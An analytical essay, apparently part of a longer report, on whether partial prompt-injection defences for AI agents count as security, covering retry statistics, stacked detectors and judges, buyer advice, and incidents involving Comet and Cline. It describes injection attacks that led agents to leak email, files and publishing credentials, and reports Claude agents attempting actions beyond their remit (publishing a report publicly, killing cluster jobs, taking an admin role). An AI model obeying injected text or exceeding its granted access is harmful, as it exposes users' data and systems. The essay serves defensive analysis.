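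Even a simple rule for the email assistant is hard to get right. Letting it write freely only to coworkers would stop most data from leaving the company. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could still make it send a coworker a message in the user's name, asking them to approve something or ignore a security alert. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies separately, when the call happens, which makes it awkward to write rules that cover several actions, such as paying each invoice only once.

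Many of the most useful agents need all three parts of the trifecta. One example is an email assistant that answers strangers using information from its owner's mailbox. Meta requires supervision of such an agent by a person or some other reliable check, but accepts that this is hard to arrange when the agent works in the background. It hopes that other models will eventually be able to supervise, which would bring back the weaknesses of a second-model judge.

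Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that deterministic controls can at least make human supervision more manageable. Most of the team is from Microsoft, and several members also worked on FIDES. They accept that such controls have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but consider the usual comparison unfair. Researchers credit an unprotected agent with every task it finishes, although a careful company would have a person approve its important actions, and they count a protected agent as failing whenever its policy blocks an action, even if a person could have approved it.

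The team therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need. An agent with basic tracking asks only about actions that its policy can't clear, and it needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. A new agent, Prudentia, also gives the model the policies so that it can take them into account when planning, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. This partly solves the problem of deciding which actions should require approval, because the code asks for approval only when it can't establish that an action is safe.

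Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once and let the agent carry out all ten. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that people would approve whatever a legitimate task required, and did not test whether people could spot a hostile email. A user who approved one by mistake would authorise everything in it.

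## Whether a defence that usually works counts as security

Restricting an agent with ordinary code can prevent it from completing nearly half its tasks. A well-trained model paired with a judge stops most injections, though not all, and loses far fewer tasks. Specialists disagree about whether such a defence counts as security.

### The case for demanding a complete fix

Willison (2025) disagrees with an argument people often make, that a mitigation that works 99% of the time is worthwhile because no security fix can be guaranteed. Parameterised queries protect completely against SQL injection, and a developer who applies them badly can correct the mistake and restore that protection. If they stopped only 99% of attacks, Willison argues, nothing people do with relational databases would be safe. Willison applies the same standard to products that claim to catch 95% of prompt injections,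 a rate that is "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

Many machines can tolerate a 1% failure rate because their failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for failures. In contests Schulhoff has run, detectors slowed the contestants down, but the contestants kept going until they got through. Schulhoff also argues from the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5, which he puts at one followed by a million zeros. A detector that caught 99% of attacks would still miss more than anyone could try in the age of the universe. This is weaker evidence than the contests, because a huge number of successful attacks could still be very hard to find.

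Schulhoff also argues that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". A developer who fixes a bug in ordinary code can be almost certain that it is gone, but after a model is trained to resist an attack, some version of the attack almost certainly still works.

People call encryption secure even though a lucky guess could reveal any secret key. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be imperfect and still count as secure, provided that breaking it would take more computing power than current technology can deliver. They don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of rented processors could beat it in a day.

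### What retries do to a 1% failure rate

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance and 300 give a 95% chance.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
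| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Making a model ten times as resistant therefore makes the attacker do about ten times as much work. That may deter someone typing emails by hand, but probably not someone running an automated search.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula usually overstates how many systems an attacker will break. The Decoder reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts a success rate of 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail, and the easy ones are less safe than the average suggests.

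Attackers who keep trying still succeed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that successful attacks on every model in Gray Swan's public contest accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios.

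An average failure rate of 1% can also describe two very different defences. One might fail at random on one message in a hundred, so an attacker could resend the same email until it got through. Another might always stop 99 texts out of a hundred and never stop the other one. Resending a blocked email would then be useless, but an attacker who found the text that worked could use it on everybody.

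Current models seem to fall between these extremes. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models each had beaten, and at least half worked again. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. One group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and against nine models.

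An attacker can search for a working injection once and then reuse it. Anthropic warns in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. The average success rate mostly reflects the attacker's failed experiments, so it is a poor guide to how well the final attack will work.

### The case for managing the risk

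David C recommends that organisations manage prompt injection like other risks they can't remove. He tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) also takes a middle position in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He calls prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking injections in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks and didn't prove that injection can't be prevented, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. If the reader is right, Willison's standard is a reasonable goal for researchers, but it doesn't give companies a complete fix today.

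Anthropic defends partial protection by comparing it with what people would otherwise do. In its study of paid testers, auto mode's judge caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also describes three incidents that the judge prevented among its own staff:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
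- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

None of these involved an attacker. A judge that stops most accidents prevents most of the harm, because nobody is trying again and again to get past it.

Against attacks, the value of a judge or detector depends on the alternative. A developer who had switched off every approval prompt is much safer with a judge. A company that had kept its agent away from customer records, but connects them because a detector is advertised as 99% effective, takes on a new risk. Schulhoff worries about this kind of overconfidence. Willison prefers an agent without access to anything dangerous, and a judge compares much less favourably with that than with a tired person clicking "approve".

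### How much a second layer adds

Defenders of partial protection also point out that a company can use several defences at once. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks and a judge also misses 1%. If their failures are independent, only 0.01% of attacks get past both. An attacker with 300 attempts then has about a 3% chance of success, compared with 95% against either defence alone.

The calculation changes if both layers tend to miss the same attacks, because it depends on how often the judge misses an attack that has already got past the detector. If the judge misses half of those, 0.5% of all attacks succeed, and an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Both layers could easily miss an injection that resembles routine business, because the text looks harmless to the detector and the resulting action looks reasonable to the judge.

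In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic claims that auto mode's two layers "fail independently" because its detector checks incoming data and its judge checks outgoing actions. Working at different points probably makes shared failures less common, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Some of Anthropic's own results show how much the benefit varies. The coding and computer tests below added only the detector, while the browsing test used auto mode with both layers.

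| Test | Successful attempts, without and with added layers | Scenarios broken, without and with added layers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 (September) | 9.26%, then 2.05% | 31, then 18 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 (September) | 2.68%, then 0.39% | 27, then 11 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 (July) | 0.45%, then 0.41% | 8, then 11 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, Opus 4.8 (July) | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 7, then 8 of 14 |
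| Web browsing, Opus 4.8 (July) | 31.5%, then 0.08% | 81, then 1 of 129 |

Auto mode did extremely well in the browsing test. About 400 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 alone, and one succeeded with both layers on. But the attacks came from tests of an earlier model, and Anthropic doesn't report that anyone revised them to get past auto mode.

The Fable 5.1 results show how retries weaken a layer of defence. The detector removed more than three-quarters of the successful attempts, but an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario still broke 18 scenarios, compared with 31 without the detector. For Mythos 5, the detector made almost no difference. The few attacks that succeeded against that model may also have been good enough to get past the detector, although the numbers are too small to be sure. The slight increases in broken scenarios are probably due to chance.

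Stacked defences helped in Microsoft's email contest, but Nasr and colleagues still got past combined detectors, possibly because the detectors shared weaknesses. Detectors trained on similar examples are likely to miss similar attacks. A rule in ordinary code about who can receive mail doesn't have the same weaknesses, so a company choosing a second layer should prefer one that works differently from the first.

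### What zero successes can prove

Some of the strongest claims for partial defences rest on tests in which no attack succeeded. Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode. Willison reports that Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar then wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Auto mode also stopped every attack on Opus 5 in the 129 browsing scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted that result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

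If 720 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as roughly 0.4%. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce no successes about 5% of the time, so the test rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. At a success rate of 0.4%, an attacker with 300 independent attempts would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

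Trajectory Labs made the 720 attempts by running 72 scenarios ten times each. If each scenario gave the same result every time, the nine repeats would add nothing, so the test would amount to 72 observations and the upper bound would be about 4%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If a successful attack works again about half the time, as in the Gray Swan contest, a standard correction from survey statistics makes the 720 attempts equivalent to about 130 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of roughly 2.3%. This estimate is approximate because the repeat rate comes from different attacks and models.

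The OpenClaw email challenge had far more attempts but tested a much narrower case. Treating its 6,000 failed attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate. That bound applies only to one assistant guarding one file from people who received almost no feedback, and more attempts would make it more precise but wouldn't extend it to other cases.

All these bounds hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and an attacker can choose different ones. In response to the Trajectory Labs result, Willison described a malicious software package whose installation would look like a normal part of running a project's tests. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, contrasted Rehberger's later attack on auto mode with the zero successful attacks in the 72 scenarios.

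The choice of test can matter more than the statistical uncertainty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that people in a public contest succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 0.41% of attempts in coding tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% in a different set of coding scenarios.

The automated attacker's success rate against Opus 5 in coding also rose, from 0.56% of attempts in July to 2.68% in September. The September test was the first in which a safety classifier could pass some requests to Opus 4.8, an easier target, which may explain part of the rise.

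### Retries, visible failures and reversible damage

Whether a defence that stops 99% of attacks is good enough depends first on how often an attacker can try. A stranger writing to one person may get only a few attempts before somebody becomes suspicious, but an attacker with an account on the same product can practise in private. An attacker can also try many victims at once. If each injection has a 0.1% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, sending one to each of 1,000 mailboxes gives a 63% chance of compromising at least one.

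David C recommends logging enough of a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to identify suspicious activity, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and their early failures may reveal them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a company blocks an attacker after ten failures, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding before being blocked. Blocking works only if the company recognises the failures and the attacker can't open another account.

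The Gray Swan contest's headline success rates leave out many harmful actions that a user might have noticed, though possibly too late to prevent them. Most scenarios counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the contest's standards for concealment about 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

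The third consideration is whether anyone can undo the damage. After the OpenClaw challenge, Willison advised against using a model wherever an injection could cause irreversible harm. Even Schulhoff, who dismisses detectors, thinks most companies have little to worry about. A chatbot that only answers questions can't do much harm if someone manipulates it, and neither can a coding agent in a sandbox with no access to outside data.

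Whether a 99% defence is enough for an email assistant depends on what the assistant can do. If it only sorts messages into folders, that defence is probably fine, because an attacker gains little and the user can move a misplaced message back. If it can forward any message to anyone, an attacker can practise elsewhere, the user may never notice, and nobody can recall the leaked mail. Willison's standard is right for the assistant that can forward mail, but applying it to the one that only sorts would mean giving up a useful product to prevent a minor nuisance.

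### Tests that would settle the matter

Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can't prove a defence is robust, only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so testers should try as hard as they can to break it. For an email assistant, they should attack the complete product, including the tools, permissions, detector and judge that its customers will use.

Anthropic's public bug bounty for Sonnet 5 had some of the features of a good security test. For a week, experts competed for prizes in 11 new scenarios without knowing which model they were attacking. According to Anthropic, 0.19% of distinct attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, so the contest couldn't measure how well the models and those protections worked together.

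A more conclusive test would give attackers full details of every layer, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human testers at AI companies. Both people and automated systems would revise their attacks against all the layers at once. Testers would record how each layer handled every attack, including attacks that another layer had already stopped, to find out whether the layers missed the same ones. They would also report how success rose with the number of attempts, and continue well beyond the first stretch without a successful attack. In the Swept AI study of chatbot secrets, some defences leaked almost nothing for more than 200 rounds before they failed.

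The test would also need many different scenarios, not repeated runs of the same few dozen. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 independent scenarios with no failures, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. The company should decide beforehand what rate it can accept, based on how often attackers could try and how much harm one successful attack would do. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

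For severe, irreversible harm, even 3,000 scenarios may be too few. Testers can instead leave the model out, as Sharma and colleagues did with Ajar, and check whether the surrounding code allows the most damaging tool calls. They would still have to look for routes the code's developers had overlooked, such as the image loading in the Superhuman leak.

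## How these proposals shape what is bought and deployed

Companies choosing an AI agent can rarely test it against thousands of scenarios. They have to rely on what their staff know about security, what vendors tell them, and whether anything has gone wrong so far. All of these tend to favour the familiar fixes, but researchers have studied how well the fixes work far more often than why people keep choosing them.

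### Habits from web security and AI

David C's explanation is that web security specialists see prompt injection as a problem they already know how to fix. This is based on conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is, but the same habit appears in published advice. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, tells developers to validate and sanitise AI input like any other user input. On a website, sanitising means neutralising the characters that a browser or database would treat as code, but a hostile email may contain no such characters.

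Trail of Bits recommends sanitisation as one measure among several, not as a cure. It also advises companies to limit what an agent can do and not to trust filters against a determined attacker. But a busy web developer could easily adopt sanitisation, which is familiar, and skip the rest.

Some web security techniques work if developers apply them after the model instead of before it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger argues that developers should apply access checks, encoding and sanitisation to the model's output. For example, code that strips external images from an email assistant's reply blocks one way to leak data, whatever the injection contained.

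In a late 2023 RedMonk interview, *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Willison complained that people versed in AI immediately suggest collecting examples of attacks and training a model to spot them. He also said that in web security, someone who finds a flaw normally works out a fix and tells everyone. Someone who finds a prompt injection flaw often has no fix to share, but a filter or a warning in the prompt at least gives the developer something to do.

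Demand probably matters as much as habit. Willison said that everyone who plays with language models wants to build a personal assistant, and that warning them about injection means telling them not to build it. A filter lets them go ahead, so explaining its flaws may not be enough to stop people proposing it when the alternative is to give up the product or some of its features. This is conjecture, but it fits the fact that people still propose these fixes after four years of published objections.

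### Moderation and security

People also confuse content moderation with security. Moderation tries to stop a model from producing offensive or dangerous text, while security tries to stop an attacker from using the model to leak data or misuse tools. Willison pointed out that a moderation failure usually causes limited harm, such as an embarrassing screenshot, while one successful injection can permanently expose private data. A filter that catches most bad outputs may therefore be adequate for moderation but not for security.

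Willison's example was Purple Llama, a set of safety tools that Meta released in December 2023. In the 27-page paper, Meta mentioned prompt injection once and described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is closer to a jailbreak. Meta didn't repeat this mistake in its later Rule of Two, so the example is weak evidence of how Meta understands prompt injection today. But vendors still use "guardrail" both for products that block offensive text and for products that block injections. A buyer who has seen a guardrail block offensive text well might reasonably but wrongly expect it to block injections too.

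The best-documented reason for misplaced confidence in these defences is the way they are tested. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured against fixed lists of attacks. Such figures could plausibly persuade a buyer, though nobody has shown how many purchases depend on them.

### Jarmul's five myths

Katharine Jarmul, a specialist in machine learning and privacy, disputed several of these beliefs in a 2025 keynote in Munich. InfoQ, a news site for software developers, summarised the talk as a list of five myths.

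| Belief | Jarmul's objection |
|---|---|
| Guardrails will protect us | Simple changes, such as asking for the answer in another language, get past them |
| Better performance makes models safer | Larger models often store personal or copyrighted training data word for word, and attackers can extract it |
| Lists of risks are enough | Official frameworks overwhelm companies with hundreds of risks and possible remedies |
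| One round of attack testing is enough | New attacks keep appearing, and the system itself changes |
| The next version will fix it | AI companies have plans for their users' data, so teams should use several providers, including models they run themselves |

The first and fourth objections apply directly to prompt injection. But Jarmul's examples of broken guardrails involve getting a model to produce forbidden content, so they show weaknesses in moderation. Other evidence, including the adaptive attacks on detectors, indicates similar weaknesses in defenses against injection.

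Her other arguments are mainly about privacy and management. The belief that the next version will fix everything is also less of a myth for injection than for privacy, because Anthropic's newer models resist injection much better than its older ones. A company could reasonably expect its next model to be harder, but not impossible, to fool.

To deal with long lists of risks, Jarmul recommends regular meetings where people from security, privacy, product, data, finance and other teams decide which threats are real for their own company. For an email assistant, that group might quickly agree that forwarded mail matters more than rude replies. She also complained that vendors use fear as a marketing tactic.

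### The detector sales cycle

Schulhoff describes how such a sale might go. A company's head of security keeps hearing about prompt injection and calls a vendor. The vendor runs an automated attack tool against the company's AI system and shows that the system can give customers bad advice or produce hate speech. The vendor then offers a detector that it says will catch almost every attack, and the alarmed customer signs a large contract.

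The demonstration may be genuine, but the customer can learn very little from it. According to Schulhoff, automated tools will find failures in any current model, so finding some doesn't show that this company has an unusual problem or much to lose. The detector's advertised score often comes from a static test. Schulhoff suggests that the detector breaks when a vendor runs its own attack tool against it. A buyer could ask to see that test.

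Schulhoff calls this account "somewhat speculative" and documents no sale, but he reports that several people in the industry told him they doubted how well many of the products work. They complained of misleading tests and of detectors that perform well mainly in English, although translating an attack is a well-known way to evade them. He doesn't name these people, so their complaints are hard to check.

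He also sells services close to the ones he recommends. He tells companies to hire an expert or retrain their security staff, while his post advertises a course in attacking AI systems that more than 1,000 people have taken, and his company offers private attack testing and advice. The published tests support what he says about detectors, but his account of how companies come to buy them is an informed guess.

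### Evidence on deployed controls

A survey could show whether companies rely on detectors, but good figures are scarce. Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, publicises a Cloud Security Alliance study whose headline finding is that more than half of organisations have had agents exceed their intended scope. This finding doesn't show which controls those organisations had in place, and it also helps Zenity's business.

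Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) asserts that a lack of confidence in security is a main reason many AI pilot projects never reach production. If so, some companies are holding back deployment instead of buying a weak defence. Red Hat sells software for running AI systems, so it has an interest in the claim.

Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the vendor Pillar Security, gives a different impression. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Fogel as saying that most organisations "are deploying agents faster than they can govern them". Both claims could be true, since cautious companies may stop at a pilot while others rush to deploy.

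The most concrete evidence is narrower and concerns approval prompts in agent products. Most of the products that Wang, Li and Tian examined ask for approval while they work, but Anthropic's figures show that many Claude Code users bypass the prompts. A survey that covered only whether a company's agents had an approval step would not detect users bypassing it.

A survey could miss other failures too. Fogel described attacks in which an allow-list of commands made the attacker's job easier, because the agent already had approval for everything the attack needed. In other cases, the agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox. Companies in both situations could truthfully have reported that they used allow-lists and sandboxes.

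### Normalisation of deviance

Companies also judge their defences by experience, and most have not had a serious injection attack that they know of. Rehberger thinks this misleads them. He borrows the phrase "normalisation of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to describe how organisations gradually come to accept departures from their own rules. The standard example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had data showing that seals in the booster rockets eroded in colder temperatures, but earlier flights had returned safely, and managers took this as a reason to keep flying.

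In Rehberger's account, the equivalent warnings are the demonstrations that researchers regularly publish of hijacked AI products. Companies see them and carry on because their own agents have worked so far. Safeguards usually weaken through temporary shortcuts that become permanent. A team might start by approving every message its email assistant sends, then exempt messages to known contacts after a month without incident, and later exempt everyone. A stranger's email could then control the company's outgoing mail, although nobody decided to allow that.

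A month without a known incident is weak evidence that a defence works, because it may only mean that nobody attacked. The 6,000 failed emails in the OpenClaw challenge at least show that people tried. A company that doesn't log suspicious activity can't tell a strong defence from a lack of attackers, and it may not know that an attack succeeded if the leak left no visible trace.

Rehberger is particularly critical of vendors that make risky choices for their users by default while warning them that the agent could be compromised. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code is a harder case than most, because Anthropic based it on tests of the judge as well as on past experience. Rehberger accuses other companies of failing to do this, although he later got past that judge himself.

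The argument's weakness is that it fits any outcome, since a disaster would confirm the warnings and the absence of one could be put down to luck. Willison made it easier to test by predicting a "challenger disaster" for coding agent security in 2026. In August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year, and he had not yet counted any incident as fulfilling the prediction.

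In an interview summarised in Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, Schulhoff instead attributed the lack of disasters to agents not yet being capable enough to do real damage. That explanation was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, since agents have become much more capable and far more people use them. Disasters may also have been avoided partly because the leading models have become more resistant and partly because attackers still find ordinary methods easier.

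### Comet's repeated patches

Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant that can read pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. Before launch, Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to attack it. In April 2025 the auditors showed that when a user asked only for a summary of a hostile web page, the page could make the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to an outside server.

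One of the auditors' exploits worked only because it contained accidental spelling mistakes. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had tried only the corrected version might have concluded that the assistant was safe from that attack.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But on 25 July, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported another injection. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that a comment on Reddit could lead Comet's assistant to give away what an attacker needed to take over the user's Perplexity account. Again, the user only had to ask for a summary. Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. The problem appeared to be solved by 13 August,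 but after publishing its findings a week later, Brave discovered that it wasn't and reported it again.

Polley's statement and Brave's findings can both be true if Perplexity blocked the attacks the auditors had found but not similar ones. Fixing a model's behaviour one attack at a time usually has this problem.

In late August Perplexity rejected two reports from the security company LayerX, calling one "a simple prompt injection" with no impact, according to BleepingComputer's *CommetJacking attack tricks Comet browser into stealing emails*. In October Brave published another attack that hid its text in images, in colours too faint for a person to notice, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

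By the end of 2025, Perplexity had combined several of the intuitive fixes. Evoke Security (2025) describes a design in which Comet asks the user to confirm sensitive actions and warns them when it detects something suspicious. Perplexity also developed BrowseSafe, which uses a fast detector and passes uncertain cases to a larger model. The Decoder reports that, by Perplexity's own figures, adding three harmless passages that resembled prompts reduced accuracy from 90% to 81%.

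Zenity found that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them out. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Four days later Zenity got around it by writing the files' address in a different form. A second patch in February worked. It uses ordinary code to stop the assistant from opening local files, regardless of the model's output, though the user can still open them.

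Ordinary code also failed the first time, much as the list of permitted sites had failed in Claude Cowork, but the developers could repair it. Schulhoff had cited Comet as a product that can't be patched without removing many of its features, and this patch did remove one, the assistant's ability to browse users' files. Few users will miss it. Losing access to their email would matter more, because working inside logged-in accounts is much of the reason to use such a browser.

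These were all demonstrations, and the people who published them had something to gain. Brave was building an agent for its own browser, and Zenity sells protection against this kind of attack. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaws that Brave and Zenity reported, and Zenity confirmed that the second patch stopped its attack. The reports may also have helped people who don't use Comet. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, an account from Brave's side, OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

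### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. In December 2025 Cline's developers set up Claude Code to sort new issues automatically. Willison explains that Claude Code could run commands and that its prompt included each issue's title, which any stranger could write.

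The arrangement probably looked low-risk because sorting bug reports is clerical work and the sorting process had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Critics of filters recommend this kind of limit. But security researcher Adnan Khan found that the sorting process shared stored files with a separate process that did have those credentials. An attacker who took over the sorting agent could tamper with the shared files and reach the credentials through the other process.

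Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. According to the timeline a reader quoted in reply to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, Khan followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, received no response, and published the findings on 9 February.

Eight days later, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release a tampered version of Cline. GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that the release installed OpenClaw, the personal-agent program, on the user's computer and changed nothing else. Cline's developers published a clean version about eight hours later. By then the tampered version had been downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*.

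Khan's findings and the theft are probably linked. Willison treats the release as an exploitation of the flaw Khan had reported, and the AI Incident Database files the findings and the theft under one incident, but the title of one report listed there describes the cause as "suspected".

Users suffered little harm because OpenClaw, the program the attacker installed, is legitimate. The attacker could have installed something that stole their passwords. The limited harm may be why the incident didn't change many minds. Willison had said in 2023 that people would need to see a real attack on real users before they took injection seriously. This was such an attack, but it did too little damage to count as the disaster he predicted.

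Most of the intuitive fixes would have suited this case poorly. Nobody was present to approve the agent's commands, and a warning in the prompt would have worked only if the model followed it. Removing the agent's ability to run commands, which sorting issues hardly requires, would have been more reliable, as would keeping its stored files separate from those of the release process. A reply to any of Khan's messages might also have prevented the incident. Cline now ties new releases to its build system instead of relying on a stored publishing credential.

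### When injection hardly matters

The simplest AI product a company can deploy is a chatbot that answers questions and, unlike Comet and Cline, has no tools or private data. Schulhoff estimates that companies don't need to worry about injection in 99% of cases. The figure is a guess, but his reasoning about simple chatbots is sound. If a user tricks a chatbot like this into producing hate speech or dangerous instructions, they could have got the same output directly from a public model, so a detector on the company's chatbot prevents very little harm.

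On this view, alarm about injection can do damage, because a company that spends its budget protecting a harmless chatbot has less left to protect the agent that reads customers' mail. Schulhoff would rather companies spent money on monitoring what their systems do and on ordinary precautions such as access permissions. He sees some use for narrow filters, for instance to stop a chatbot from discussing competitors.

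It is hard to tell which chatbots are harmless. Meta's support chatbot on Instagram could help reset accounts. In the RedMonk interview, Willison described an attack on Google's chatbot Bard that stole users' earlier conversations through an image link. A company should check what its chatbot can read and where its output goes before deciding to spend nothing on defenses, and check again whenever somebody connects it to another system.

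### Advice to buyers

The clearest official advice to buyers comes from David C of the NCSC, who says a company's risk owners, as well as its developers, should understand that no "product or appliance" can fully remove the risk of prompt injection. He adds that many training courses for AI developers cover prompt injection but some don't, so a buyer can't assume that a supplier's engineers have studied it.

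The order of his advice matters as much as its contents. The first step is to design the system with safeguards in ordinary code that limit what it can do. Methods that make a model harder to fool, such as marking outside text, come next, and monitoring continues once the system is running. A company that starts with a detector and leaves the agent's permissions for later has reversed this order. He links these steps to ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard on AI security that buyers can cite in a contract.

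Independent specialists broadly agree about permissions but disagree about testing. Jarmul and Trail of Bits recommend attacking a system regularly. Schulhoff thinks attacking the model alone is a waste of money for anyone but the AI laboratories, because the model will always fail somewhere, and that companies should test the connections between the model and their other software. The Comet and Cline cases support testing the whole product repeatedly, because one audit before launch didn't find all of Comet's problems, and testing Claude alone would not have revealed that Cline's sorting agent shared files with the release process.

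Fogel adds that monitoring has to work as fast as the agent, since an attack may be over in minutes, and recommends credentials that expire quickly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Quick expiry matters even when the agent never had direct access to the credential, as with Cline's stored credential.

A company buying an email assistant could first ask the supplier what the assistant can still do after it reads a stranger's message, and which of those actions ordinary code can block. If the supplier answers with a detection rate, the buyer should ask who chose the attacks, whether anyone revised them to get past the detector, and how many attempts the attackers had. The buyer should also find out who reads reports from outside researchers and how quickly they reply.
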